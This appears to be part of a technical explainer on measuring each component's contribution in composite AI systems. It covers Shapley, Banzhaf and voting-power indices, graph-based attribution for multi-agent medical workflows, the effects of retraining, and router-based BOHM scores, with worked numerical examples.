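Each reviewing model in the release gate outputs only yes or no, without access to the other verdicts. Most components of a composite system return scores or text, and many take the output of earlier components as input. Engineers also tune components to work with particular other components. Each of these differences breaks an assumption behind the Shapley and Banzhaf values, even if the components' errors are independent.

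### More than two ways to take part

A coalition function can give the whole system a graded score, such as accuracy, but each player is still either in the coalition or out of it. This was a problem when the approver H could say yes, say no or stay silent, because the auditor had to pick two of the three.

*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013) describes games without this limit. In a (j, k) game, each voter chooses one of j ordered levels, and the group's decision has one of k ordered levels. Raising a vote must never lower the decision. An ordinary simple game is a (2, 2) game, and a yes-or-no vote with abstention is a (3, 2) game.

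The Banzhaf value of a voter then measures how often the decision changes when that voter moves down one level, over all combinations of the others' choices. Suppose that silence from H counts as consent. Moving H from yes to silence never changes the outcome, while moving H from silence to no changes it in half of the combinations of the models' votes. H's value is therefore 0 + 1/2, which shows an auditor that H can affect the outcome only by refusing. Each model's value rises from 1/4 to 1/3 because a change can now pass at two of H's three levels.

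The same steps work for measured scores. In the question-answering pipeline, the generator G could be absent, small or large. Adding the small generator raises the score by 0.46 on average, and replacing it with the large one raises the score by another 0.13. The sum, 0.59, is G's Banzhaf value when the only choices were a large generator or none. Including the small generator also raises the value of the retriever R from 0.14 to 0.17 if all three levels of G count equally.

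For the Shapley–Shubik index, voters announce their levels in random order, and the voter whose announcement first makes the decision certain gets the credit. One example in *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* is structured like a small release gate. A change ships if the approver says yes and the two reviewers do not both object, but any of the three may also say "unsure". The approver's index is 0.81 and each reviewer's is 0.09, compared with 0.67 and 0.17 if all three could only approve or object. The reviewers lose power partly because a reviewer's "unsure" counts as approval, so each objects in a third of cases instead of half. The approver's "unsure" counts as a refusal, so the approver also says yes less often and the reviewers' verdicts matter in fewer cases.

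That calculation treats all three levels as equally likely, which is a stronger assumption than treating yes and no as equally likely. Abstention is rare in some legislatures and common in others, so the paper also defines versions of both indices in which each voter has its own probabilities. If all three voters almost never said "unsure" and otherwise approved and objected equally often, each reviewer's index would be close to 0.17.

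### Scores and text

Many components return a number on a continuous scale, such as a risk score between 0 and 1. In a continuous voting game, the rule turns the voters' scores into a final score that is also between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value is the average rise in the final score when one voter's score goes from 0 to 1. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the voters again announce their scores in random order. Each announcement narrows the range of final scores still possible, and a voter's index is the average length of the range its announcement rules out. These indices always add up to 1, because in every order the range shrinks from length 1 to a single point. The paper leaves this as a conjecture, but it follows directly from the definition.

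Suppose three reviewers score the risk of a change, with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the system takes the weighted average, each reviewer's influence equals its weight, so the third has almost none. If the system takes the weighted median, the middle score when each is counted in proportion to its weight, any two reviewers outweigh the third, so all three have an influence of 1/3 under both values. The median is less sensitive than the average to one extreme score, but here it also greatly increases the third reviewer's influence.

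Text has no highest or lowest level, so the analyst has to decide what a component might have written instead. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) studies the same difficulty in a simpler case, where voters rank several options. It defines a voter's influence as the probability that replacing that voter's ranking with a different one changes the winner.

If a model ranks three draft answers and the system always returns its first choice, the model has complete control over which draft is returned, but its influence score depends on how the analyst varies the ranking. There are six possible rankings. If the analyst replaces the model's ranking with one of the other five at random, four of those five put a different draft first, so the model's influence is 4/5. If the analyst only swaps drafts that are next to each other in the ranking, one of the two possible swaps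 changes the first choice, so the influence is 1/2. Kurz and colleagues therefore divide every voter's score by a dictator's score, so that complete control always counts as 1. They also report that allowing only neighbouring swaps would not change the main findings of their application, the election of the head of the International Monetary Fund.

With more than two options, influence also depends on how the system combines its components' rankings. In one example, three groups of 6, 5 and 3 voters rank five candidates, and five common voting methods can each elect a different candidate from the same rankings. An engineer who has several models rank draft answers also has to choose a method for combining the rankings.

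Dividing by a dictator's score is harder for free text because nobody can list every answer a model might have given. The analyst has to choose alternatives to compare against, such as a second answer from the same model, an answer from a weaker model, or no answer. If a model nearly always writes the same thing, comparing its answer with another of its own will give it an influence close to zero, even if it writes the system's entire output.

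### When later components read earlier ones

Shapley's formula uses a single score for each coalition. But when agents read one another's text, the same coalition may score differently if its agents run in a different order, and removing one agent changes what the later ones read.

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by working from the text of a single run. Their Semantic Cooperative Games turn the record of the run into a graph of statements, as follows:

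1. Start from the items in the final output that earn points on a marking scheme.
2. Have a language model find the earlier statements that each item came from, then the sources of those statements, and so on until it reaches statements with no earlier source.
3. Label each step from sources to a new statement with the agent that took it.
4. For each scored item, list the groups of agents whose steps are enough to produce it, and drop any group that contains a smaller sufficient group.
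5. Treat each item as a simple game won by the remaining groups, calculate its dividends, and split them equally as in the ordinary Shapley value.

One of the medical examples has four agents. Agent A lists the patient's details and symptoms from the record. Agent B uses these to diagnose a heart attack and to halve the dose of a drug. Agent C makes the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis earns 10 points and the prescription earns 20.

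The diagnosis needs either A and B together or C alone, so its dividends are 10 for A and B, 10 for C and −10 for all three. The prescription needs the dose, which needs A and B. Since A and B can also supply the diagnosis, C is unnecessary, and the sufficient group is A, B and D. Jiang and colleagues give the Shapley values, and the other two columns follow from the same graph:

| Agent | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out |
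|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.33 | 7.5 | 20 |
| B | 8.33 | 7.5 | 20 |
| C | 6.67 | 7.5 | 0 |
| D | 6.67 | 5 | 20 |

C and D have the same Shapley value, although deleting D's step would lose 20 points and deleting C's would lose none. C's diagnosis is a backup for the one that A and B reach together.

### How closely the graph matches the reruns

Jiang and colleagues prove that their values equal the classical Shapley values under three conditions. The score must depend only on which agents take part, the record must include every way of reaching each scored item, and no agent's text may hide another's or have a different effect in a different order. Under these conditions, each coalition's score from the graph equals its score from a rerun, so the Shapley values agree. The theorem therefore does not cover chains where order matters, which is where reruns cause the most trouble. In such a chain,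 the semantic value measures something different from the classical Shapley value, namely each agent's share in the text that one run happened to produce.

The three-agent medical test meets the conditions by design, because the agents worked separately on parts of each of the 50 questions and the system combined their answers afterwards. The method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.814 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that estimated the shares directly. These results come from the main analysis, which excludes items that the grader marked inconsistently. In a sample of 206 items, the grader gave conflicting marks to at least one coalition on 22%.

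The paper gives two figures for the reduction in model calls. The 85.7% in the abstract comes from this test, where the method used 13.7 calls per question and the exact calculation used 95.9. The 93.3% in the introduction comes from a supplementary test with four agents, where the counts were 13.8 and 207.0. The introduction claims that the method "matches" the exact calculation at that reduction, but the rank correlation in the four-agent test was only 0.665. The reduction depends only on the number of coalitions, not on how accurate the values are. With ten agents, one run would replace 1,023 runs, one for each coalition, which is a reduction of 99.9%.

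### Trusting a model to read the record

The graph depends on the language model that reads the record. Jiang and colleagues had five models read the same 200 runs and compared four of them with the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents' rankings agreed well, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.96, but for three of the four models, the links in the graph overlapped with Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10% or less. One model may treat a bleeding risk and the resulting change of dose as a single statement while another separates them, but both will usually assign the work to the same agent. The agents' shares varied more than their rankings did, so a company that wants to divide a payment this way should check whether a second model gives similar amounts.

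They also tested 160 of the links by rerunning single agents. With the original text, the agent produced the expected statement 96% of the time. The rate was still 96% when they only reworded the text, but fell to 2% when they deleted the statements that supposedly supported the expected one. Overall, 149 of the 160 links passed. This is good evidence that the links in the graph are real, but the test can't detect links the model missed.

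Missed links did cause errors in the main test. One question offered 7 points for recognising that a patient's ulcers might indicate leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Agent A wrote that the ulcers should raise a strong suspicion of it, and agent B stated the diagnosis outright. Either answer alone earned the 7 points when the grader scored the coalitions, so each agent should have received 3.5. The model that read the record treated B's wording as too definite to count and gave all 7 to A.

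Even a correct graph may not show which agent's removal would harm the system most. In a workflow for medical safety questions, one agent supplied the facts of the case, another assessed the risk and a third decided what the patient should do next. The risk assessor received 38% of the semantic value, but when the researchers removed the agents one at a time, its removal accounted for only 5% of the total loss. The agent that decided the next step received 22% of the value and accounted for 78% of the loss. This last agent could probably judge the risk from the facts, but no later agent could replace its decision.

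In another workflow, the final agent only merged and formatted the other agents' work. Its semantic value was very low because it added no new content, yet the score fell sharply when the researchers tampered with its instructions. An auditor looking for the agent an attacker would most like to control should therefore test for it directly instead of relying on the semantic value.

### Switched off or retrained

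Engineers often fit components to one another. They may train a generator on passages from one particular retriever, or rewrite a checker's prompt until it catches that generator's usual mistakes. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen inside a fixed group of models, which had a similar effect. Switching off the retriever in such a system gives the generator inputs unlike those it was trained on, so part of the drop in score may come from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the missing passages.

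Suppose that a generator trained to work without passages would score 0.50 alone and 0.58 with the checker C, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for the existing generator. The scores with R present stay the same. The Shapley values are then:

| Player | Retriever switched off | Generator retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever R | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Generator G | 0.587 | 0.633 |
| Checker C | 0.037 | 0.033 |

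About a third of R's original value came from the generator's dependence on it. R's leave-one-out loss also falls, from 0.26 to 0.18. If the search index fails tonight, the pipeline will lose 0.26, because nobody can retrain the generator in time. If the company is deciding whether to build the next version without retrieval, the relevant loss is 0.18.

Retraining also changes the player itself, because the generator in the coalition {G} no longer has the same weights as the one in {R, G}. The 0.633 therefore measures what the company can achieve with this kind of generator, not what the deployed generator contributes. An auditor investigating a particular failure needs to know the deployed generator's contribution. Negative values should also become less common after retraining, since a generator can learn to ignore a component that misleads it.

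The pipeline needs only one extra generator, but a system with ten parts that all adapt to one another could need a new training run for each of its 1,024 coalitions. Training a single generator on a mix of examples with and without passages takes less compute and covers every coalition in the pipeline. However, this generator may perform slightly worse with passages than one trained only on examples with passages, and the values describe the company's product only if the company deploys this generator.

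### What a router has learned

Some systems keep adapting after release. A router that chooses among models or tools can learn from results which ones to favour, and an analyst can read its current preferences without running the system with different coalitions of components. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) turns these preferences into an attribution called BOHM, short for "Byproduct Of Hierarchical Metadata".

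The router chooses in stages, and its weights at each stage add up to 1. A component's BOHM score is the product of the weights on the path to it. Suppose the router gives a weight of 0.6 to a group of two large models, then 0.7 to one model in the group and 0.3 to the other. The models score 0.42 and 0.18, which add up to the group's 0.6. A group's score always equals the sum of its components' scores, however many stages there are.

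Armstrong states that BOHM describes the deployed router's preferences, not a component's intrinsic or counterfactual value. The paper's learning rule raises a component's weight after a success and lowers it after a failure. With two components, the weights settle in inverse proportion to their error rates. If one model is right 98% of the time and the other 96%, their error rates are 2% and 4%, and their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. In a game where a coalition succeeds if any of its members is right, and the models' errors are independent, their Shapley values are 0.51 and 0.49. The two models are therefore worth almost the same in this game, although the router has good reason to prefer the more accurate one.

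Armstrong tested the method on 18 language models and 880 programming problems. The router tried one model per problem and saw only that model's result. Its final scores had an average Kendall correlation of 0.74 with the models' actual success rates. The exact Shapley values for the same kind of game correlated at 0.98, but calculating them required all 15,840 results. The router also benefited from its groups, because Armstrong had grouped the models by their success on the same problems. With random groups, the correlation was 0.51. A second grouping, based on a general knowledge test and a smaller set of models, worked about as well as the original, so the groups do not have to come from the same problems.

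A single component's score can also rest on very few decisions, because each decision updates only the weights on one path. Armstrong compared the scores with measured quality for regions, sites and individual cells in four mobile phone networks. The scores agreed best with measured quality for sites in 101 of 167 comparisons, for regions in 65 and for cells in one. An analyst with a short routing history may therefore learn more from group scores than from the scores of individual components.

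### Preferences compared with coalitions

In Armstrong's most useful comparison, five language models each chose among five tools, which were also language models, on seven benchmarks. He based the BOHM scores on each model's choices on 100 problems with all five tools available. For the Shapley values, he offered each model all 31 non-empty subsets of the tools, let it choose one tool from each subset, and graded the answer.

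The Kendall correlation between the BOHM and Shapley rankings of the tools ranged from −0.80 to 1.00 across the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. It averaged 0.22 in the nine combinations where the model's favourite tool was also the most accurate. In the other 26 it averaged about 0.01, so the BOHM ranking gave almost no indication of the Shapley ranking.

The results for one model, GLM-5.1, on programming problems show how the two can differ:

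| Tool | BOHM | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.15 | −0.11 |

GLM-5.1 sent 69% of the problems to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the same problems. With only 100 problems, the small difference between these two tools' Shapley values could be noise. The results for the last three tools are harder to attribute to noise. Qwen3-Coder-480B has a BOHM score near zero but a substantial Shapley value, while the two tools below it have larger BOHM scores and negative Shapley values. A BOHM score can't be negative, so it can't show that a tool does harm.

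Armstrong suggests using such disagreements to find capability that a system underuses. That is reasonable, but most of the 31 menus never occurred in normal use, so the Shapley values also depend on how GLM-5.1 chooses from menus it would rarely be given. If an engineer deleted Qwen3-Coder-480B, the system would probably lose little as long as GLM-5.1 kept routing problems as it does now. The loss could be much larger if gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both unavailable. To check whether the router underuses a good tool, the engineer can send that tool a sample of the problems that now go to the most-used tool and compare the answers.
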